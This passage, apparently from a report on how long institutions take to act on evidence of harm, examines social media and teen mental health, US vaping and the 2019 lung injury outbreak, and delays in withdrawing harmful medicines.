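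The company, now called Meta, also ran an experiment in 2020, code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and said they compared themselves with others less. According to After Babel, one employee warned that keeping such results secret would be like what the tobacco companies did. Court filings made the findings public in November 2025. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed, and that participants' answers reflected bad publicity about the company. That is possible, because people who give up an app know they have done so and may expect to feel better. But every trial of this kind has the same weakness, and Meta could have published the results with that warning.

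Secrecy accounts for only a small part of the 19 years. If the company had published the 2019 slide at once, the finding would have become public 20 to 32 months earlier, depending on when in 2019 employees made the slide. The two American advisories followed the leak by 20 months. At the same pace, they would have appeared between September 2020 and August 2021, about 17 years after Facebook's launch instead of 19. Even this two-year difference assumes that the associations would have reacted to the research, but the psychologists' association took nearly five years to issue an advisory after the 2018 letter.

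Early publication might have made a bigger difference to the content of the advice. The company could connect what users saw and did on Instagram with how they said they felt. With that information, the associations could have advised on particular features as well as on supervision and time limits.

### Why the evidence stayed disputed

Surveys usually find that the heaviest users of social media are in the worst mental health. After Babel describes Kelly and colleagues' 2019 analysis of 10,904 British 14-year-olds as one of the most informative. Teenagers who used social media for at least five hours a day met the criteria for depression about twice as often as those who used it for less than one hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65. But the researchers measured use and depression at the same time, so the figures can't show whether heavy use made teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers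 spent more time online.

Following the same people over time helps to some extent. In a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. The Surgeon General's advisory relied on this study when it warned that teenagers who used social media for more than three hours a day had double the risk of poor mental health. However, Mansfield and colleagues point out that the associations shrink when researchers account for how participants felt at the start. Other conditions in teenagers' lives, such as poverty or a pandemic, can affect both their mood and their time online.

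Studies also measure social media use poorly. Most ask teenagers to estimate their own screen time, and those estimates are inaccurate and biased. Even an accurate total would not distinguish an hour of messaging friends from an hour of looking at posts about self-harm.

Mansfield and colleagues examined 25 reviews of this research published since 2020, chosen from those that had attracted the most attention online. The associations varied widely, and most of the underlying studies were surveys at a single point in time. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews assessed the quality of the studies they covered, but only four used those assessments in their main findings. Choosing reviews by the attention they attract could favour striking claims, so this sample may make the field look weaker than it is.

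Facebook's launch provided a better test. The site reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which let the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not. Using a national survey of student health, they found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a small average effect. The students were young adults using an early version of the site, so the result is weak evidence about 13-year-olds on Instagram. But the economists published their analysis in 2022 using survey answers from 2008 or earlier, so someone with access to the survey could have found the effect more than ten years sooner.

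After Babel also cites studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened as fast internet spread, especially among young women and girls. These studies have the advantage of covering whole populations, but fast internet also brought online games, streaming and pornography, so it is hard to blame social media alone.

Experiments avoid reverse causation because researchers choose at random who gives up social media. In 2025 Burnell and colleagues combined 32 such trials and found that cutting down reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. After Babel calls the improvement substantial and stresses that most of the trials lasted only a week or two.

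The largest trials found small effects. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues ran two experiments with about 35,000 adult users of Facebook and Instagram, some of whom left the platform for six weeks and the rest for one. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the one-week group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram for six weeks scored 0.041 better. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

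A small average can conceal a large effect on a few people. If one user in ten improved by 0.6 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average improvement would be 0.06. In Allcott and colleagues' breakdown by age and sex, the Instagram effect appeared to come mainly from women under 25. Some young people also benefit from social media. Velez and colleagues cite a report of lower anxiety and suicide risk among LGBTQ youth who felt safe and understood in at least one online space. Averaging such users with those who are harmed can produce a figure close to zero that describes neither group.

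Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that trials may also miss harms altogether. Leaving a platform doesn't necessarily reverse the effects of years spent on it. Someone who stops using a language-learning app for a week will still speak the language, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. A short trial can even make a harm look like a benefit. Smokers who quit are irritable for the first two weeks, so a two-week trial would suggest that smoking improves mood.

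The most serious difficulty is that users affect one another. A teenager who leaves Instagram while her friends stay may feel left out, but if they all left, they might spend more time together. A trial that removes individuals at random measures the effect of leaving alone, while a law or school-wide ban is meant to make everyone leave together. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such problems could explain why some trials contradict each other. In one experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised, while in another, those who deactivated it became more hostile to other groups.

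If weak results from trials don't count against the idea that social media is harmful, as this argument implies, it is hard to say what evidence would. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend running experiments on whole groups of connected people, combining them with simulations and observational data, and testing particular design features. Testing features is the most useful of these for regulators, who can order a company to change a feature but are unlikely to abolish social media.

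Companies already have much of the necessary data, including detailed records of what users do over many years. According to Mansfield and colleagues, companies have very rarely let independent scientists use it, and joint projects tend to leave out children for privacy reasons. Outside researchers therefore know least about children, the users who cause the most concern. This is one reason Orben and Matias argue that the science of digital harms is too slow.

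### Too late or too soon

The best argument that institutions waited too long concerns harms that don't depend on the dispute about depression. Besides the sexual advances and bullying in Béjar's survey, After Babel quotes an employee of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, who counted around 10,000 user reports of sextortion a month and thought the true number was much higher. Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images, and its harm to victims is clear without a controlled trial. An advisory is also easy to revise and requires no proof of causation. The UK's chief medical officers recommended precautions in 2019 while admitting that the evidence was unsettled, and American bodies could have done the same. Waiting for better proof also makes it harder to get, because once nearly every teenager uses a product, few non-users are left for comparison.

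Those who think the 2023 warnings went beyond the evidence can cite a December 2023 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions. Seven months after the advisories, the Academies' committee reported on its review of the research. According to Mansfield and colleagues, it concluded that the published studies did not show that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level. Official warnings can also lead to bad laws. Mansfield and colleagues object that time limits and age limits shift responsibility to parents, or require unproven age checks, and do little about harmful content. They cite South Korea, which barred under-16s from online games at night for ten years, apparently without effect. Such limits can also cut isolated teenagers off from people who support them.

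Both sides have a stake in the debate. Haidt wrote a bestselling book on the harms of social media, and two of Mansfield's co-authors disclose that they contribute to a research project with Meta.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing severe harms to individual children with the average effect on all children. The UK government's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) separates the two. The National Academies' conclusion concerns the average effect, and it doesn't contradict the psychologists' advisory, which made no claim of general harm, or Murthy's statement that safety remained unproven. Murthy's warning about double the risk was more open to criticism, because many readers would take it to mean that social media caused the difference. The charge of going beyond the evidence applies more strongly to his June 2024 call for warning labels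 on social media and to laws that exclude a whole age group from it.

The critics of delay have the better case on sexual approaches, bullying and persuasive design. The paediatricians had described some of these dangers in 2011, and by August 2018 the psychologists' association had received a detailed complaint about its own profession. Waiting was easier to defend on depression, although the student health survey shows that researchers could have produced better evidence much sooner.

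### Age limits, lawsuits and the psychiatrists' document

Australia went furthest with age limits. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and the law took effect in December 2025. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a *British Medical Journal* study in which researchers questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and three months afterwards. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. About two-thirds of participants had met an age check, often one that simply asked for their age. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account.

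Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. Because use hardly fell, the study can't show whether using social media less would improve children's mental health. It mainly shows that enforcement was weak in the first three months, and the researchers expect the full effects to take years. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change so far in children's use of AI chatbots, despite fears that it would rise. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved towards similar laws without waiting for longer studies.

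The American Psychiatric Association has been much more cautious. In June 2026 one of its committees approved the resource document by Velez and colleagues, which offers clinicians general information and is not a practice guideline. The association attaches a notice that the views are the authors' own. Velez and colleagues describe the links between social media use and mental health as small and variable, and ask for better research. They cite an estimate that 17% of people worldwide have a social media "addiction", but note that neither diagnostic manual recognises such a disorder. Even so, they recommend questionnaires to identify problem use and talking treatments for it. Twenty-two years after Facebook's launch, clinicians are therefore receiving advice on treating a problem that has no agreed diagnosis.

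American courts have had the greatest effect on the companies. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and had put children at risk. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. A judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

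No second verdict has followed in Los Angeles. One teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, after the other companies had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In the next trial, which combined two teenagers' cases, all four companies settled by early November on confidential terms (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). A verdict about one plaintiff could not resolve the scientific dispute, because jurors decide whether a company's conduct harmed a particular person, and they can give weight to internal documents that contain no evidence about the average user.

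The largest result came in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states, eight days into a trial in Oakland, California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to Facebook and Instagram. Users under 18 will have a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of "likes" from these users, stop notifications during school hours and pay for an independent auditor. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

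Meta will release about 30% of the settlement money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a matching sum between them (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta's daily limit will also fall to one hour if competitors agree to similar terms. Nobody has tested whether these limits improve teenagers' mental health, and they are open to the same objections as earlier time limits. The outside auditor may prove more valuable, because it will be able to examine Meta's information and report concerns to the states.

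The states' investigation followed the 2021 leak, according to Ortutay and Chan. The states sued in 2023 and settled in August 2026, four years and 11 months after the first newspaper report. The internal research therefore led to binding changes through state prosecutors and consumer law, without an order from any health body.

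## Vaping: slow on nicotine addiction, fast on lung injury

E-cigarettes heat a liquid into an aerosol that users inhale. The liquid usually contains nicotine, but some products contain THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. In the United States, vaping has led to nicotine addiction among teenagers and, in 2019, an outbreak of severe lung injury, and the same agencies had to deal with both. The Surgeon General issued an advisory on teenage vaping about 11 years after e-cigarettes reached the country. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued an advisory on the lung injury 51 days after state officials first heard of it. That speed made the early warnings less precise, and they covered vaping in general although most patients had used THC products.

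### Nicotine and teenagers

E-cigarettes first went on sale in 2004, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of E-Cigarette-Related Illness and Injury*, and the medical review *Vaping* dates their American introduction to 2007. As early as July 2009, the FDA published laboratory tests of e-cigarettes, along with experts' concern that the devices could increase nicotine addiction among young people. It was already stopping shipments at the border because it considered e-cigarettes unapproved drug-delivery devices.

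Importers sued the FDA, and in December 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could treat e-cigarettes as medical products only if sellers made medical claims for them. Otherwise it could regulate them only under the tobacco law that Congress had passed in 2009. That law automatically covered only cigarettes, rolling tobacco and smokeless tobacco, so the FDA had to write a rule extending it to e-cigarettes. It announced the plan in April 2011, proposed the rule in April 2014 and put it into effect in August 2016, five years and eight months after the court's ruling. Until then no federal law prohibited shops from selling e-cigarettes to children, though most states had passed their own age limits.

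Meanwhile, the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which CDC and the FDA run in schools every year, recorded the increase. The table gives the share of high school students who had vaped in the previous 30 days.

| Year | Share who vaped | Event that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | FDA says it will extend tobacco law to e-cigarettes |
| 2012 | 2.8% | Lorillard, a cigarette maker, buys the e-cigarette brand blu |
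| 2013 | 4.5% | CDC reports that teenage use has doubled |
| 2014 | 13.4% | FDA proposes its rule |
| 2015 | 16.0% | Juul goes on sale |
| 2016 | 11.3% | FDA's rule takes effect; Surgeon General publishes a full report |
| 2017 | 11.7% | FDA postpones its product reviews |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Surgeon General issues an advisory |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Lung injury outbreak; Congress raises the minimum age to 21 |
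| 2020 | 19.6% | FDA restricts flavoured cartridges |
| 2021 | 11.3% | FDA authorises an e-cigarette for the first time |
| 2022 | 14.1% | FDA orders Juul off the market, then suspends the order |
| 2023 | 10.0% | Juul settles with six states and Washington, D.C. |
| 2024 | 7.8% | FDA authorises menthol e-cigarettes for the first time |

The 2021 figure isn't comparable with the others, because many students answered from home during the pandemic. All the figures measure use rather than addiction, so a student who vaped once counts the same as one who vapes all day. Frequent use is a better sign of dependence, and in 2019 about a third of the high school students who vaped did so on at least 20 of the previous 30 days.

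The CDC reported in 2013 that teenage e-cigarette use had doubled between 2011 and 2012, as its second-in-command, Anne Schuchat, recalled in *Examining the Response to Lung Illnesses and Rising Youth Electronic Cigarette Use*, her November 2019 testimony to the Senate. Acting on the figures took longer, partly because the FDA had no power over e-cigarettes until its rule was ready. Some of the later hesitation was understandable, since the problem seemed to be easing when teenage use fell in 2016 and barely changed in 2017.

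Then vaping rose 78% in one year as Juul, a device that looks like a USB stick, spread through high schools. Newer devices of this kind use nicotine salts, which let people inhale more nicotine with less irritation, as Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues explain in *Syndromic Surveillance for E-cigarette or Vaping Associated Lung Injury* (2020).

The Surgeon General's advisory of December 2018 came about a month after CDC published that year's survey results, but more than five years after CDC's 2013 report and more than nine years after the FDA's 2009 warning. When the advisory came out, about 3.6 million middle and high school students were vaping. The Surgeon General had published a full report on the subject two years earlier.

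Decisions on individual products took even longer. The 2016 rule required manufacturers to show that selling each product was appropriate for public health, but it let existing products stay on sale while companies prepared their applications. In 2017 the FDA moved the deadline for applications to 2022. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued, and a court brought the deadline forward. The pandemic then delayed it to September 2020.

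The FDA first authorised an e-cigarette, a tobacco-flavoured Vuse device, in October 2021, about 14 years after e-cigarettes arrived. Its January 2020 restrictions covered flavoured cartridges but not disposables, and many teenagers switched to disposables. The agency ordered Juul off the market in June 2022, but a court blocked the order a day later, and in July 2025 the agency authorised Juul's tobacco and menthol products.

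### From a hospital ward to a national warning

Doctors at one hospital uncovered the lung injury by comparing their patients. Around July 4, 2019, three teenagers with severe, unexplained lung damage arrived one after another at Children's Hospital of Wisconsin, soon after another teenager with matching symptoms. Lynn D'Andrea, the only lung specialist on duty that week, suspected a common cause. The doctors took long histories and found that all of the patients vaped, according to WisContext's *Meet The Wisconsin Doctors Who Uncovered The Vaping Illness Outbreak* (2019).

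On July 8 D'Andrea telephoned the hospital's chief medical officer. The hospital told the county health department, whose head called a state official he had known for 15 years. By July 10 the state had reports of five previously healthy adolescents with severe lung injuries, as Pray, Atti and colleagues describe in *E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury Among Clusters of Patients* (2020). These calls were not routine. A lung specialist in California told WisContext that intensive care doctors report very little to health authorities, because patients with failing lungs are not unusual.

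| Date | Event | Days since July 10, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2019 | Wisconsin alerts doctors and the press | 15 |
| August 1 | Wisconsin alerts CDC | 22 |
| August 8 | Wisconsin alerts all state health departments | 29 |
| August 16 | CDC asks doctors nationwide to report cases | 37 |
| August 30 | CDC issues a health advisory | 51 |
| September 6 | A medical journal publishes an account of 53 patients | 58 |
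| November 8 | CDC reports vitamin E acetate in patients' lungs | 121 |
| December 20 | A study with a comparison group supports the finding | 163 |

Publicity helped officials find cases. After the July 25 announcement, a doctor in Illinois called Wisconsin about a similar patient, and Illinois officials found two more within days by phoning hospitals. States had reported 215 possible cases by August 27 and 805 by September 24, according to *Characteristics of a Multistate Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with E-cigarette Use*.

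The journal article came a week after the national advisory, so an action delay measured from it would be negative. Wisconsin's July 25 alert is a better starting point because it was the first public account of the outbreak, and it gives a delay of 36 days. But doctors had published isolated cases of lung injury before. CDC's *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Using E-Cigarette Products* (2019), the August 30 advisory, cites a 2017 article on severe lung injury from vaping cannabis oil. Counting from that article would make the delay more than two years, though the patient may not have had the same illness.

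To combine reports from different states, CDC needed a common definition of a case. Schier, Meiman and colleagues (2019), in *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use*, set out four conditions for a confirmed case:

- The patient had vaped, or inhaled superheated cannabis concentrate, in the 90 days before symptoms began.
- A chest X-ray or scan showed abnormal patches in the lungs.
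- Initial tests found no lung infection.
- The medical record suggested no other plausible diagnosis, such as heart disease or cancer.

A case was "probable" if the patient had an infection, or had not been fully tested for one, but the doctors thought infection alone did not explain the illness. No laboratory test could identify the injury directly. The definition was deliberately broad, so it probably included some people with other illnesses. It also counted only people who had vaped, so the fact that every patient had vaped could not itself prove that vaping was the cause.

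### What the emergency records contained

The CDC already had a system that might have detected the outbreak before doctors did. The National Syndromic Surveillance Program, which began as a way to detect bioterrorism, collects records of about 70% of the country's emergency department visits, most within a day. Once the first cases were known, Hartnett and colleagues searched records going back to January 2017 in two ways. They looked for words about vaping, including slang, in patients' stated reasons for coming, and for diagnosis codes consistent with the injury in people aged 11 to 34 who were too ill to go home.

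The search for lung injuries found that the rate of diagnoses rose suddenly in the week of June 2, 2019. From then on, it was 3.4 times as high as before among males and twice as high among females. Mentions of shortness of breath in vaping-related visits began to rise in the same week. These increases suggested that the outbreak was new, and that doctors had not been overlooking the same illness at the same level for years.

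The search for vaping found that, among patients aged 10 to 19, the rate of visits that mentioned it had climbed from 4 per million at the start of 2017 to 83 per million in early August 2019, a twentyfold increase that had set off no alarm. Vaping among high school students little more than doubled over the same period, so growing use explains only part of the rise. Hospital staff may also have become more likely to record vaping, especially after the news from Wisconsin. Hartnett and colleagues list nicotine poisoning, cannabis intoxication and early, scattered cases of the lung injury among the other possible causes, and conclude that the rise needs more study.

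The system missed the rise because nobody had programmed it to look for vaping. It doesn't flag health problems automatically, according to a report carried by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, and the outbreak became visible only after researchers chose which symptoms and ages to search for. Even in August, vaping came up in only about one in 12,000 visits by young people. Investigators could use the records to date and measure a harm that doctors had already described, but the records were of little use for discovering it. Similar searches for harms from AI would have the same limit.

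An automatic alarm might not have caught the lung injury much sooner. The change in early June came a little over five weeks before the state heard from the hospital, so even a perfect search could have saved only about five weeks. A real search would have done worse, because the recommended diagnosis codes appeared in the records of only 23% of 159 known patients aged 11 to 34 in Illinois. An alarm on all vaping-related visits could have gone off a year or more earlier, but investigators would then have faced a mixture of complaints with no obvious common cause.

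### Tracing vitamin E acetate

Interviews pointed to cannabis products before laboratory tests did. Schuchat told the Senate that 86% of 867 patients in a report published on October 28 had used products containing THC in the three months before they fell ill, while 11% had used only nicotine.

Pray and colleagues studied eight Wisconsin patients from three groups of friends. All eight vaped both nicotine and THC every day. Half had used nicotine products for 33 months or more and THC cartridges for about nine months or more, and none had recently changed brand or supplier. Yet they all fell ill between June 18 and July 21. The most likely explanation was that the cartridges' contents had changed. All eight had bought cartridges labelled "Dank Vapes" from illicit dealers, and all five of the THC cartridges that the FDA tested contained vitamin E acetate, an oily additive used to dilute the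 more expensive THC oil. It is generally harmless in food supplements and skin creams but may interfere with lung function when inhaled.

Tests in Minnesota suggested that the additive was new. *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients* reports that a laboratory found it in products police seized in 2019 but not in the few it tested from 2018. If the additive was new, the dangerous product had been on sale for only months when doctors noticed the harm. Measuring the detection delay from 2007, when e-cigarettes arrived, would give 12 years instead.

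On November 8, CDC announced that it had found vitamin E acetate in lung fluid from all 29 patients it had tested, according to *Review of Cases of E-Cigarette or Vaping Product Use-Associated Lung Injury (EVALI)*. Without samples from healthy people, nobody could tell whether this was unusual. The December study included such samples and found vitamin E acetate in 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 people without the illness, according to CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping* (2020).

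The evidence against vitamin E acetate is strong, but it doesn't account for every patient. Nationally, 14% of patients with data on product use reported using only nicotine, according to Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues (2020) in *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak*. Some of them were probably mistaken or hiding something. Ghinai, Navon and colleagues (2020) report in *Characteristics of Persons Who Report Using Only Nicotine-Containing Products Among Interviewed Patients* that 19 of 121 Illinois patients at first said they had used only nicotine products. Two were teenagers who had answered with their parents present and gave a different account in private. Interviews, medical records and urine tests showed that eight others had used cannabis in some form. The remaining nine, 7% of the 121, showed no sign of cannabis use, but only three of them had taken a urine test and none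 met the definition of a confirmed case.

By February 18, 2020, states had reported 2,807 people who were hospitalized or died, and had confirmed 68 deaths. Weekly admissions had peaked in mid-September 2019, about two weeks after the national advisory. CDC attributes the decline to public awareness, the removal of vitamin E acetate from some products and police action, but it can't say how much each contributed. The warnings may have saved fewer people than dealers' decisions to stop using the additive.

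### The cost of a broad warning

CDC's August 30 advisory told people worried about the illness to "consider refraining from using e-cigarette products", although it noted that many patients had used cannabis products. It also told everyone not to buy vaping products on the street. A week later, CDC extended the suggestion to consider stopping to everyone who vaped. *Characteristics of Hospitalized and Nonhospitalized Patients in a Nationwide Outbreak* (Chatham-Stephens, Roguski and colleagues, 2019) shows that the agency was still giving this advice on November 22, though by then the agency also specifically told people not to vape THC. By January 24, 2020, CDC had narrowed its main warning to THC products, especially those from informal sources such as friends and dealers.

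Critics objected as early as September 2019, when the BMJ's *Responding to public health emergencies in an age of distrust* argued that the known toxic chemicals in e-cigarette vapour occur at lower levels than in cigarette smoke, and so were unlikely to cause a sudden illness that smoking does not. It preferred the FDA's approach of warning people about bootleg products, particularly cannabis ones. The argument was reasonable but incomplete, because an unknown contaminant could also have entered nicotine liquids.

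In August the broad warning was defensible. CDC did not know the cause, some patients reported using only nicotine, and teenagers had reasons to lie about an illegal drug. If the contaminant had been in nicotine products too, a warning about cannabis alone would have left many people exposed. The case for the broad warning was much weaker after November 8, when CDC had both the interviews and the first laboratory results, but the agency kept the general advice for at least two more weeks. Its name for the illness, "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury" (EVALI), also refers to the device rather than the additive.

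The main danger of the general warning was that smokers would decide that they might as well keep smoking. Several surveys found that beliefs did move in that direction:

- In England, the share of smokers who thought e-cigarettes less harmful than cigarettes fell from 37.0% before the outbreak to 30.9% afterwards, according to Tattan-Birch, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Association of the US Outbreak of Vaping-Associated Lung Injury With Perceived Harm*. The share who thought them more harmful rose from 12.7% to 17.2%.
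- In the United States, Morgan, Silver and Cappella (2021), in *How did beliefs and perceptions about e-cigarettes change after national news coverage*, surveyed one group of current and former smokers in late August 2019 and another a month later. The average rating of e-cigarettes' harm rose from 2.67 to 2.90 on a four-point scale.
- Among young people, the share who thought vaping less harmful than smoking fell between 2017 and early 2020 from 61.3% to 34.0% in the United States and from 77.3% to 62.2% in England, according to *Exposure to negative news stories about vaping and harm perceptions of vaping*. The decline accelerated during the outbreak.

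The surveys can't separate the effect of CDC's wording from the effect of frightening news about teenagers on ventilators. Opinion among American adults was also turning against vaping before the outbreak, between 2017 and 2018, according to *Perceived Comparative Harm of Cigarettes and Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems*. In England, *Trends in Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes vs Cigarettes Among Adults Who Smoke* (Jackson, Tattan-Birch and colleagues, 2024) found that the late-2019 change in opinion had largely reversed by the end of 2020. The American effect may have lasted longer. *News that Takes Your Breath Away* (Dave, Dench and colleagues, 2020) found that perceptions of risk remained high, with many consumers believing that e-cigarettes were more dangerous than cigarettes.

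The warning also seems to have reached the wrong people. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, people who had never vaped became more convinced that e-cigarettes would damage their lungs, while current users did not. But these surveys measured beliefs, so they don't show how many smokers gave up on switching or how many vapers went back to cigarettes.

Fear of vaping may have helped teenagers. The share of high school students who vaped fell from 27.5% in spring 2019 to 19.6% in early 2020, before the pandemic closed most schools. Young vapers who thought they risked a lung injury had twice the odds of intending to quit, according to Truth Initiative's *Outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries linked with lower intentions to use e-cigarettes*. But people who already want to quit may be more willing to believe in the risk, and Juul withdrew its fruit and mint flavours during the same months. The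 same warning could have helped a teenager who had never smoked but harmed an adult who was using e-cigarettes to quit smoking.

### British and American advice to smokers

British officials distinguished more clearly between the two audiences. Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, had estimated in 2015 that vaping was about 95% less harmful than smoking, and encouraged smokers to switch. Critics pointed out that this figure relied heavily on the opinions of a small panel of experts. During the American outbreak, the agency repeated its advice to smokers and warned vapers to avoid home-made and illicit liquids. It could give this advice with some confidence because British law already banned vitamins in nicotine liquids.

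American advice was more guarded. The August 2019 advisory said e-cigarettes might help some adults quit smoking but called the evidence inconclusive, and it directed smokers to counselling and approved medicines. By February 2020 CDC was advising people who had switched to e-cigarettes not to go back to smoking, and those who chose to vape to give up cigarettes completely. That was closer to the British position, though CDC still did not encourage smokers to take up vaping. Both countries advised people who had never smoked not to start vaping.

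The difference reflects which group officials worried about more. American agencies were facing a surge in teenage vaping, while British agencies concentrated on adult smokers. Smoking kills about 75,000 people a year in England alone. Jackson and colleagues consider e-cigarettes an effective way to stop smoking, which supports the British advice for adults. But despite official encouragement, 57% of smokers in England thought by June 2023 that vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

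Youth vaping, which had preoccupied the Americans, became a problem in Britain too. Young people's use of disposable e-cigarettes grew rapidly from June 2021, and news about it probably contributed to smokers' worsening opinion of vaping. The government banned the sale of disposables in June 2025, four years after the rise began.

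## Medicines and consumer products: delays counted across many cases

The delays for gaming, social media and vaping may not be typical, because these cases are well known partly for the arguments over how officials handled them. Medicines offer a much larger sample. For 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects, the median time from the first published report to the first withdrawal was six years, and three years for those launched after 1960. Figures for household products are less complete. Officials have issued some alerts within weeks of a laboratory result, but one dangerous infant sleeper stayed on sale for more than nine years.

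### Three intervals for 462 medicines

Onakpoya and colleagues tried to find every prescription medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn anywhere in the world because of an adverse reaction. They searched WHO's lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books for withdrawals between 1950 and 2014, and found 644 products. They removed herbal and over-the-counter remedies, products withdrawn for purely commercial reasons and a few others, which left 462. For each medicine they recorded the years of its launch, the first published report of the reaction, and the first withdrawal in any country.

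The table gives the median for each interval, with the range for the middle half of the medicines in brackets.

| Interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report (detection delay) | 8 years (2 to 20) | 4 years (1 to 10) |
| First report to first withdrawal (action delay) | 6 years (1 to 15) | 3 years (0 to 8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6 to 34) | 10 years (3 to 19) |

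The first two rows don't add up to the third because medians, unlike averages, can't be added. The ranges are very wide. About a quarter of the medicines were withdrawn from at least one market within a year of the first report, and another quarter weren't withdrawn anywhere for 15 years or more.

Waiting for clinical trials doesn't explain most of these delays. In 71% of cases, the best evidence available before the withdrawal was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients, though more of these reports may have accumulated while regulators waited. Only about 7% of withdrawals rested on randomised trials or systematic reviews. The share of withdrawn drugs for which case reports were the main evidence fell from 85% of those launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the later group has only 26 drugs.

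### Earlier reports did not bring earlier decisions

Onakpoya and colleagues also checked whether drugs whose side effects were published sooner after launch were withdrawn sooner after publication, and found no relationship. They suggest that regulators found it hard to establish causes and acted inconsistently once they had reports. Rawson replies that there was no reason to expect the two delays to be related. Doctors may take years to recognise a reaction that then leads to a withdrawal within days, and a reaction reported soon after launch may not be serious enough to require one.

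Early reports are still valuable. If a report comes five years sooner and the regulator takes the same three years to act, the withdrawal also comes five years sooner. But the finding suggests that better detection alone won't make regulators decide faster.

Onakpoya and colleagues and Rawson disagree about whether those decisions have become faster over time. The original team saw no consistent improvement among drugs launched after 1960. Rawson grouped the same data by launch date and saw a dramatic one:

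| Launch period | Number of medicines | Median detection delay | Median action delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 years | 16 years |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 years | 5 years |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 years | 2 years |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 year | 1 year |

The last row is unreliable because the data end in 2013, but the row for 1976–1990 is much more reliable. Even the newest of those drugs had about 23 years in which it could be withdrawn, and three-quarters of the group were withdrawn within 12 years of launch, so the data probably omit few long delays. The fall from five years to two therefore looks at least partly real. Onakpoya and colleagues note that from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the full sample.

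Rawson also objects to including very old medicines. Twenty-three of the 462 came out before 1900, and 187 before 1961, the year of the thalidomide disaster. That disaster led many countries to set up agencies to monitor drug safety. The three-year median is therefore a better benchmark for modern regulators than the six-year one.

### Deaths, overdoses and misuse

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined 95 drugs for which death was a stated reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year, and 38 (47%) after more than two years. This interval had not shortened in 60 years. The 2013 cut-off should have made withdrawals of recent drugs look faster by excluding later ones, which strengthens the evidence that there was no improvement.

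Drugs were withdrawn an average of 13 years after the first reported death when the deaths were from overdoses, compared with four years when they occurred at normal doses. The longest interval was for the sedative phenobarbital, which had its first reported death in 1929 and was first withdrawn in 1985, in Sweden. One likely reason is that regulators judge a drug mainly by what happens when patients take it as directed, and treat overdoses as misuse.

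Weight-loss drugs show a similar difference. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied 25 that left the market between 1964 and 2009. Both delays were much shorter for heart damage than for abuse or dependence:

| Reason for withdrawal | Median time from launch to first report | Median time from first report to withdrawal |
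|---|---|---|
| Heart damage (8 drugs) | 5.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Abuse or dependence (13 drugs) | 15 years | 7 years |

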